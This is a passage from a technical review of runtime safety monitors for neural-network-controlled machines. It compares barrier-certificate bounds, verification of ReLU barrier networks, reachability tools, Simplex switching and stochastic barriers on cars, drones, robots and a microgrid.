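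In the tests, every network passed. For two of them, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver for formulas of this kind, took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two others. The method took 145 seconds on a network with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, but it took 36 minutes and three million cells on one with only two layers of 64, so its running time depends on more than the size of the network.

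The method examines only a bounded region, and the published conditions do not rule out the machine leaving that region while h is still positive. One test system, a cart balancing a pole, was examined for pole speeds of up to 2 radians per second. If h is positive at that speed, the pole could speed up and enter states that the proof does not cover. An engineer therefore has to show separately that the safe set does not reach the edge of the region, or that something else keeps the machine inside it.

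### An exact test at the edge

ReLU networks have kinks where two linear pieces meet, and the slope of h is undefined there. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove an exact condition that handles these kinks. It applies Nagumo's test separately to each linear piece that forms part of the edge of the safe set, requiring that the machine's motion not make h fall on that piece.

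An earlier method by Zhang and colleagues checked every combination of pieces that meet. If ten pieces share a corner, that method needs 1,023 checks, while the new condition needs at most ten.

To find the pieces, the algorithm picks a state with a positive score and one with a negative score, then repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches the edge. It then follows the edge from piece to piece, and finds them all if the edge is connected. An optimiser searches each piece for a state where h falls. Any such state proves that the network is not a valid barrier function.

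If the optimiser finds no violation, that proves none exists only when the machine's equations are linear. For other machines, Ren and colleagues use dReal. If dReal finds no violation, that proves none exists, but a violation it reports may be a numerical error because it works with a small tolerance.

The algorithm gave a definite result for all 24 networks in the tests, rejecting several. The method of Zhang and colleagues verified only five. The new algorithm is still slow for systems with many state variables. A network of 32 neurons took 3.9 seconds for a system with two state variables, while one of 20 neurons took about five and a half hours for a system with six (the published times appear to be in seconds).

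| Method | Largest barrier network | State numbers | Running time | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaisi and colleagues | 20 neurons in one layer (control tests) | 2 to 3 | 9 to 18 seconds | A guarantee for a learned model |
| Vertovec and colleagues | 512 neurons in three layers | 2 to 4 | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes | A guarantee or a counterexample |
| Ren and colleagues | 192 neurons in two layers | 2 to 6 | 4 seconds to 8.6 hours | A guarantee or a counterexample |

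None of these methods calculates the time before the system becomes unsafe. The guarantees differ in which controller they cover. Vertovec and colleagues can prove that a safe action exists in every state, which is what a shield needs. The other two methods check the machine with a particular controller in place, so the guarantee ends if a different controller takes over after the hold. All three guarantees also depend on how often the controller acts. The step-by-step proof covers only the sampling instants, while the other two assume that the controller can revise its action continuously.

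### How a steep network shortens the time

For a ReLU network, L_h is the steepest slope of any linear piece in the safe set. The kinks do not affect this cap.

Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input quickly gives a cap on the network's slope. This cap is sound but may be far too high. For example, two ReLUs can compute the absolute value function, and the product is 2 even though the function's slope is never steeper than 1. If a network performs this calculation three times in a row, the output is the same but the product is 8.

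The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in L_h on the car from the earlier examples, with h0 unchanged. The car is 20 metres from the obstacle and driving in a straight line at 12.5 metres per second:

| Position and formula | L_h = 0.0635 | L_h = 0.635 |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the obstacle, sharp form | 65 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Facing the obstacle, EnergyShield's formula | 42 ms | 6.6 ms |
| Obstacle directly to the side, sharp form | 317 ms | 146 ms |

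With the larger constant, the car facing the obstacle can no longer wait for a reply. Moving it farther away would not help, because even the highest possible h for that heading gives only 15 milliseconds under the sharp form, less than one sampling period. The side-on car loses only about half of its certified time, which depends roughly logarithmically on L_h. The loss is the same whether the network is ten times steeper or the engineer's upper bound on its slope is ten times too high.

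Since the scale of h cancels, only the ratio of slope to score matters, and training can make it worse. A network trained mainly to separate safe states from unsafe ones may be nearly flat inside the safe set and very steep at its edge. Suppose its score is 1 throughout the safe set but falls steadily to −1 across a strip one metre wide at the edge. The slope there is 2 per metre, so the monitor can certify at most half a metre of travel, however far the car is from the edge. At 12.5 metres per second, that is 40 milliseconds.

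The verification methods can also provide better values of L_h. The algorithm of Vaisi and colleagues visits every linear piece of the safe island, so the steepest slope among them is a valid L_h there. The slope bounds of Vertovec and colleagues could provide an upper limit on the slope in each cell. Ren and colleagues examine only the pieces along the edge, which is not enough because the network may be steeper inside.

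An engineer could also avoid L_h by computing the cell-by-cell bounds for the held action instead of the best available one. These bounds would give M, the limit on how fast h can fall, for the simpler formula h0/M. They would have to cover every cell the machine could reach during the hold.

### Alarms when proof is out of reach

For the drone, Yu and colleagues assumed they could run the system but did not have its equations. This rules out a proof for every state, so they monitored the system as it ran and used the failures to retrain the networks.

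The paper's first monitor, CertPM, raises an alarm if the drone is in an unsafe state, if h is negative, or if h is falling faster than the barrier condition allows. It estimates the rate from two consecutive values of h, so it has to wait for the next observation, which came 0.1 seconds later in the tests. If there is no alarm, this shows only that the monitor found no violation in the states it observed.

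The other monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon the drone could reach an unsafe state, a state with negative h or a state where the barrier condition fails. It assumes that the drone can accelerate in any direction up to a fixed limit, and searches for the fastest path to such a state. If the limit is right and the search finds the fastest path, the estimate is sound, meaning that the drone cannot arrive any earlier.

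But PredPM guarantees neither its time estimate nor its alarm, because its search is approximate. If the search misses the fastest path to an unsafe region, the estimate is too long. Suppose a drone is 10 metres from an unsafe region, approaching it at 1 metre per second, and can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. It could arrive in 2.7 seconds, but a search that considers only accelerations up to 1 metre per second squared would return 3.6 seconds.

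The printed rule for PredPM raises the alarm when an estimate is above a threshold. This must be a mistake, because the paper's introduction says "below" and the highest thresholds flagged the most states in the tests.

After 1,000 monitored flights, Yu and colleagues retrained the controller and barrier function on the flagged states. For comparison, a simple monitor flagged only states that were already unsafe. These are averages over 50 further flights, and the PredPM row uses the highest of the three sets of thresholds in the main results:

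| Retraining data | States flagged | Time outside unsafe states | Time with h ≥ 0 | Time barrier condition held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Simple monitor | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| PredPM | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

CertPM flagged fewer states than the simple monitor but led to a safer controller. It flags some states before anything has gone wrong, and the controller can learn from these to act earlier.

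The repaired barrier function is still unsuitable for certifying how long the drone will remain safe. After retraining with CertPM, h was never negative, but the drone still spent 0.87 per cent of the time in unsafe states. The network must therefore have scored some unsafe states as safe, and a monitor that relied on it could certify more time for a drone that was already colliding. The barrier condition also still failed about 9 per cent of the time.

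In another test, a ship with a six-dimensional state had to avoid 32 others. The controller was already safe almost all the time, so Yu and colleagues retrained only the barrier function, first after 15,000 monitored runs and then after 20,000 more. Violations of the barrier condition became much less frequent. Yu and colleagues recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time, and warn that retraining could in principle make a controller worse, although this did not happen in their tests.

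Monitoring can also show that a machine has changed after deployment, for instance because its brakes have worn. The engineer may not need a full new proof. The method of Vertovec and colleagues checks each cell separately, so if the barrier network stays the same, the engineer needs to recheck only the cells where the machine now moves differently. But retraining the network to correct its score in one place can change the score everywhere, so the engineer then has to verify the sign of h and calculate L_h again before the monitor can use the new network.

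## What other methods compute the remaining time?

If an engineer has no usable barrier function, or its certified times are too short, a monitor can calculate directly where the machine could go. Most methods that do this report only whether the machine could become unsafe within a fixed period, whereas EnergyShield's monitor reports how long it has left. Several of these methods could also report the time left with a small change.

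### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis starts with a set that contains every state the machine might be in now. It then calculates a set that contains every state the machine could be in during the next short step, and repeats this for later steps. The machine is certified safe until the first step whose set contains an unsafe state. If none of the first ten sets contains one, for example, the machine is safe for ten steps. If a shield has to take over afterwards, "unsafe" should mean anywhere outside the safe set, as it does for the barrier bound.

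In the earlier example where x shrinks, x started at 1.1, fell at a rate of x per second and was safe above 0.1. Suppose the starting value is known only to within 0.05, so the lowest possible path starts at 1.05 and reaches 0.1 after 2.35 seconds. With steps of half a second, the first four sets stay above 0.1 and the fifth does not, so the certified time is 2.0 seconds. Steps of a tenth of a second raise it to 2.3 seconds. The sharp form of the barrier bound gave only 0.65 seconds, even with an exact starting value.

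For most machines, no formula gives the exact sets of reachable states, so the software uses simpler shapes that are slightly too large. Each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess accumulates. A long forecast may therefore include an unsafe state that the machine could never reach.

### A robot whose network keeps acting

The sets are harder to calculate if the neural network controller chooses new actions along the way, because the software must also enclose every action the network might choose. POLAR-Express, a tool for such systems, approximates the network and the machine's motion with polynomials and adds an interval that covers the error. In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ran it on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second, while the robot was operating.

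The robot's network had learned to turn left from 100 demonstrations without obstacles. The researchers then put obstacles in the robot's path. Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express calculated the sets of positions the robot could reach over the next few steps. If any of these sets overlapped an obstacle, a backup controller steered the robot around it. The network resumed control once the sets predicted under its control were clear. In the runs shown, the robot got past single and multiple obstacles.

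Increasing the forecast from 10 steps to 30 raised the backup controller's share of the driving time from 27.0 to 32.5 per cent. The published figures imply that the trip lengthened from about 78 to 89 seconds. Part of these increases comes from using a yes-or-no answer, since an overlap at step 30 triggers the backup just as an overlap at step 2 does. The tool already calculates the sets in order, so it could report the first step that overlaps. The network could then stay in control until the remaining time was just enough for the backup to take over.

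At 10 steps, POLAR-Express took 0.2 seconds or less on average when its polynomials for the motion had a degree of 3 or less. Yang, Zhan and colleagues assume that the robot's estimated position is exact and that the backup controller is safe, but they acknowledge that the backup could lead the robot into states from which the network cannot recover.

### Boxes fast enough for a drone

Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (2022), made the calculation much faster by using boxes, which need only a lowest and a highest value for each number in the state. They rewrote the machine's equations as a system twice the size, half of which tracks the lowest values and half the highest. A single simulation of this larger system encloses every path the disturbances could cause.

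The boxes can be loose. For example, a drone's sideways acceleration depends partly on the sine of its roll angle. If the angle lies between 0 and 0.1 radians, the sine lies between 0 and 0.1, but the formula Llanes and colleagues use gives a range from −0.1 to 0.2, three times as wide.

The method was tested on two real quadrotors, each weighing 700 grams and carrying a small computer. Eight numbers described the state of the pair. The software calculated the boxes in less than 5 milliseconds, and the control loop ran 100 times a second. When an unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point, the filter changed the controller's commands and kept the drones apart.

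The flight shows that the calculation is fast enough, but it is weak evidence that the method handles disturbances. The limit on unexpected sideways acceleration was 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second squared, about a twenty-millionth of gravity, and even a light draught would cause more than that. With limits this small, the boxes are hardly wider than a single simulated path.

These boxes describe what would happen under a backup controller. The filter checks whether that controller could bring the drones into a small, previously verified region within one second. It therefore does not calculate how long the current action stays safe, but it helps determine whether the machine can still recover when the certified time ends, which the certified time alone does not show. As printed, the check tests only whether the box reaches the verified region and does not rule out a collision on the way, so an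 engineer should also test every earlier box against the unsafe states.

The filter evaluates its barrier function at every corner of a box, and each number added to the state doubles the corner count. With two drones, the box has 256 corners. A third drone would add five numbers to the state and raise the total to 8,192.

### Replacing an optimiser with a network

Some shields solve an optimisation problem at every step, which makes their future behaviour slow to predict. In *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) train a neural network to imitate such a shield. They calculate boxes for the system with the network in place of the shield, then enlarge the boxes to cover the difference between the two.

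In one test, the software took about 2.15 seconds to calculate boxes covering the next 10 seconds of motion from each of 12 starting sets, or about 0.18 seconds per set. The system had only two numbers in its state. The test used the boxes to check performance, specifically whether the shield would leave the system stuck at the edge of an obstacle instead of letting it reach its goal. An engineer could also check the boxes for the first overlap with an unsafe state.

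How much the boxes are enlarged depends on the largest error the network can make. Ajeyemi and colleagues use 0.19, the largest error they found during training on a grid of 99,472 points. As with a lookup table, the error could be larger between the points, so the boxes are not yet proven to contain every path.

The formula for the enlargement can give a tighter bound than the barrier bound's exponential because it uses a one-sided Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly two neighbouring paths can separate and is negative if they always converge. In the shrinking example, the ordinary constant is 1 and the one-sided constant is −1. If two paths start 0.1 apart, the upper bound on the gap between them after 2.4 seconds is about 1.1 with the ordinary constant and about 0.009 with the one-sided constant.

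### Planned actions without new sensing

Some learned robot controllers choose a short sequence of actions and carry it out before using their sensors again. This is easier to analyse than the Turtlebot in one respect, because the actions are fixed and the software has to compute only the robot's motion. But any error in the starting state can grow until the robot senses again, so it should sense again before the first overlap.

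A barrier bound that holds for every action also covers a planned sequence. For the car 20 metres from an obstacle, dividing the margin r − r_min by the fastest rate at which any steering could reduce it gave about 520 milliseconds. The car could safely carry out any 25 planned steering angles, each lasting 20 milliseconds, as long as its speed stayed constant. If the plan turns the car away early, the car may never leave the safe set. The general bound cannot show this, but reachable sets calculated for that plan could.

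### Barrier-based Simplex

In their version of the Simplex architecture, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a barrier function to decide when the backup controller takes over. They first prove that the backup keeps the system safe wherever h is positive. At the start of each sampling period T, the monitor then predicts h at the end of the period under the proposed action:

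predicted h = h + ḣ·T + ḧ·T²/2 + …

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h and ḧ is the rate at which ḣ changes. The monitor stops after a chosen number of terms and subtracts λ, a limit on the error from leaving out the rest. If the result is zero or negative, the backup takes over.

The limit λ is valid only while the state stays within fixed operating limits, such as a range of voltages. Damare and colleagues therefore calculate how far each number in the state could move in one period and switch to the backup if the state is that close to an operating limit. This solves the earlier problem of a held action carrying a car past the speed for which its constants are valid.

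EnergyShield's monitor returns how long an action may continue, while this one returns a yes or no for a single period. This monitor could use the same expression to compute a time by searching for the longest period over which the lower limit on h stays positive. If the expression included only its first two terms, h and ḣ·T, this search would be the second-derivative method described earlier.

The proof wrongly assumes that h stays at or above its predicted final value throughout the period, but h can dip and recover. Let s run from 0 to 1 over one period, and suppose h equals 1 − 5s + 5s². Three terms predict this curve exactly, so λ is zero and the predicted h at the end is 1. The monitor approves the action, although h falls to −0.25 halfway through. Checking the predicted curve's lowest value instead of its final value corrects the mistake.

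### What happened in the microgrid

A microgrid is a small electricity network that can run with or without the main grid. Damare and colleagues simulated one with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, with a conventional controller as the backup. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The sampling period was 3.2 milliseconds.

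One experiment measured how early the monitor switched by replacing the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, 2.3 volts below the upper limit. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit 2.8 periods (about 9 milliseconds) later. The bound therefore makes the monitor switch only a little early here, partly because it covers only the next period and uses the direction in which h is changing.

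The monitor used a model of the microgrid, while the tests ran on a more detailed simulator. In this configuration, the voltages from the two differed by at most about 0.4 volts across 100 comparison runs. The 2.3-volt margin covered this difference, although the proof does not account for it.

The researchers also searched for starting states in which small changes to the network's input made it output a dangerous action. They tried 100,000 states in each of three configurations and found 8, 6 and 5 such cases. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the monitor and backup in place. The monitor never had to switch to the backup in ordinary runs. Leaving the network in control had a benefit, because it brought the voltage to its target faster than the backup did, in 67.5 milliseconds instead of 102.3 in the simplest configuration.

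The rule for returning control to the network uses a rough estimate of the remaining time. The monitor divides h by the size of h's current rate of change and returns control only if the result is at least m periods. The estimate can be wrong because the rate can change, but an error does not endanger the system, since the monitor checks the network's action again in every period. With m between 2 and 4, the backup stayed in control for an average of 7 to 19 periods.

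### Certificates for a limited horizon

A barrier function can also act as an enclosure, because its safe set contains every state the machine can reach from inside it. In *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to produce a new barrier function for each starting set while a car is driving. The solver dReal then checks the function and rejects it if the network has made a mistake, which causes a delay but doesn't compromise safety.

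The car in the tests needed an answer within two seconds, the length of each planning interval. FOSSIL, an existing tool that searches for a barrier function from scratch, succeeded in time in 78 per cent of cases. The new method succeeded in 99 per cent. It required 10 hours of preparation, after which each answer took less than 0.7 seconds.

The conditions that dReal checks do not include time, although the paper's abstract describes these functions as dependent on a time horizon. The horizon is the two seconds for which the software simulates a sample of paths. The software then draws a region around these paths and enlarges it. The barrier function guarantees safety only until the car leaves this region, and the method does not prove that every path stays inside for two seconds. To guarantee the full two seconds, an engineer would have to make the region too large for the car to leave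 in that time, even at its highest speed and turning rate. A valid barrier function would be harder to find for such a region.

### Bounds on the present state

All these calculations require the machine's current state. An interval observer gives a lower and an upper limit on each number in that state and updates the limits from sensor readings. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, builds one for systems that contain a neural network.

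The observer uses two modified copies of the network, one for each limit. Suppose a neuron calculates 2a − 3b, where a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1. Its lowest value is −1, when a is lowest and b is highest, and its highest value is 4, when a is highest and b is lowest. The copies apply this rule in every layer.

In a simulation of one car following another, the limits enclosed the true positions, speeds and accelerations for all 100 seconds. Xiang also proves conditions under which the limits settle to a bounded width, but this example cannot satisfy them because the sensors measure the distance between the cars and not where either is on the road. No measurement can therefore correct an error that shifts both positions equally. Such an error hardly matters for avoiding a collision, which depends on the distance between the cars.

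An interval observer computes upper and lower limits on the system's state, not a remaining time. These limits can serve as the starting box for reachability analysis or supply the state error ε that the barrier bound needs. Unlike the largest error found in testing, the limits are proven to hold if the model and the assumed limits on the inputs are correct.

### Tables of the shortest time

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the time itself. In one version, the software covers the state space with a grid and stores, for each point, the shortest time in which any permitted action could take the machine out of the safe set. Points outside the set get a time of zero. For every other point, the software finds the action that leads out soonest, then adds the time taken by a small move under that action to the time stored where the move ends. It repeats this across the grid until the values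 settle.

The earlier car is 60 metres from a wall and moving at 20 metres per second. If it can accelerate by up to 5 metres per second squared, the table stores 0.47 seconds, the time it takes to leave the safe set at full acceleration. No controller can make it leave sooner, so this time remains valid even if a neural network keeps choosing new actions. The engineer would have to calculate a separate table for coasting to get its time of 1.0 second.

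The method can be very accurate, but the table grows quickly. With 50 values for each number in the state, it needs:

| Machine | Numbers in the state | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Car approaching a wall | 2 | 2,500 |
| Car steering around an obstacle | 3 | 125,000 |
| Two drones | 8 | 39 trillion |

At one byte per entry, the table for the drones would fill 39 terabytes. Ajeyemi and colleagues also describe these methods as accurate but poorly suited to large systems and potentially too computationally demanding to run in real time. For a small system, an engineer can calculate the table in advance, so the monitor only has to look up a value. As with EnergyShield's table, the values must include a correction for grid errors and for states between the entries.

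### A probability instead of a guarantee

Every certified time so far relies on a limit on the disturbances, but some models have no such limit. If random noise can be arbitrarily large, the machine has some chance of leaving the safe set in any period, however short, so a monitor cannot guarantee any time above zero.

A stochastic barrier function limits the probability of leaving instead. Damare and colleagues mention earlier work by Prajna and colleagues on this approach. In one common form, the function B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set and, inside it, rises by no more than c per second on average. If B starts at B0, then

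probability of leaving within T seconds ≤ B0 + c·T.

(Here T is any length of time, not the sampling period.) The reason is that the sum of B and c times the remaining time cannot rise on average, and it starts at B0 + c·T. A quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average reaches 1 with probability no greater than its starting value. The system can leave the safe set only if the sum reaches 1.

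Suppose B0 is 0.01 and c is 0.001 per second. The chance that the machine leaves the safe region within 10 seconds is then at most 2 per cent. An engineer who accepts a risk of 5 per cent can solve the formula for time and get 40 seconds. The machine may still leave at any point in that period, so the 40 seconds are not a certified time. The formula allows up to a 1 per cent chance that it leaves almost immediately.

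The risk also adds up each time a monitor renews its approval. If each hold has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and the car makes 25 holds a second, it makes 90,000 in an hour, and the total risk for that hour could be as high as 9 per cent. An engineer therefore has to set the acceptable risk for a whole journey and divide it among the holds.

### How the methods compare

The running times below were measured on different computers and for different machines, so they show only the rough scale. The EnergyShield figures are for the car driving toward an obstacle 20 metres away.

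| Method | What it returns | Main assumptions | Time needed during operation | How tight it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyShield's barrier bound | A time for one held action | Exact state and model, known Lipschitz constants | A short calculation or table lookup | 42 of 985 milliseconds |
| POLAR-Express on the Turtlebot | Yes or no over a fixed number of steps | Exact position and model, safe backup | Under 0.2 seconds on average for 10 steps | Looser over longer forecasts |
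| Boxes for two drones | Whether the backup can reach a verified region within a second | Limited disturbances, verified backup | Under 5 milliseconds | Looser as disturbances grow |
| Neural-assisted boxes | Boxes for the next 10 seconds | A proven limit on the network's error | About 0.2 seconds per starting set | Depends on the network's error and whether paths converge |
| Barrier-based Simplex | Yes or no for one period | Exact model, verified backup | Within a 3.2-millisecond period | Switched about 3 periods before a violation |
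| Neural barrier certificates | Yes or no within a simulated region | The machine stays in the region | Under 0.7 seconds | Limited by a simple quadratic shape |
| Interval observer | Limits on the present state | Exact model, limited inputs | Two modified copies of the network and a small simulation | Depends on what the sensors measure |
| Hamilton–Jacobi table | The shortest time to leave under any action | Exact model, few numbers in the state | One table lookup | Close to exact on a fine grid |
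| Stochastic barrier function | A limit on the probability of leaving within a given time | A correct model of the noise | One evaluation of a formula | May be far above the true probability |
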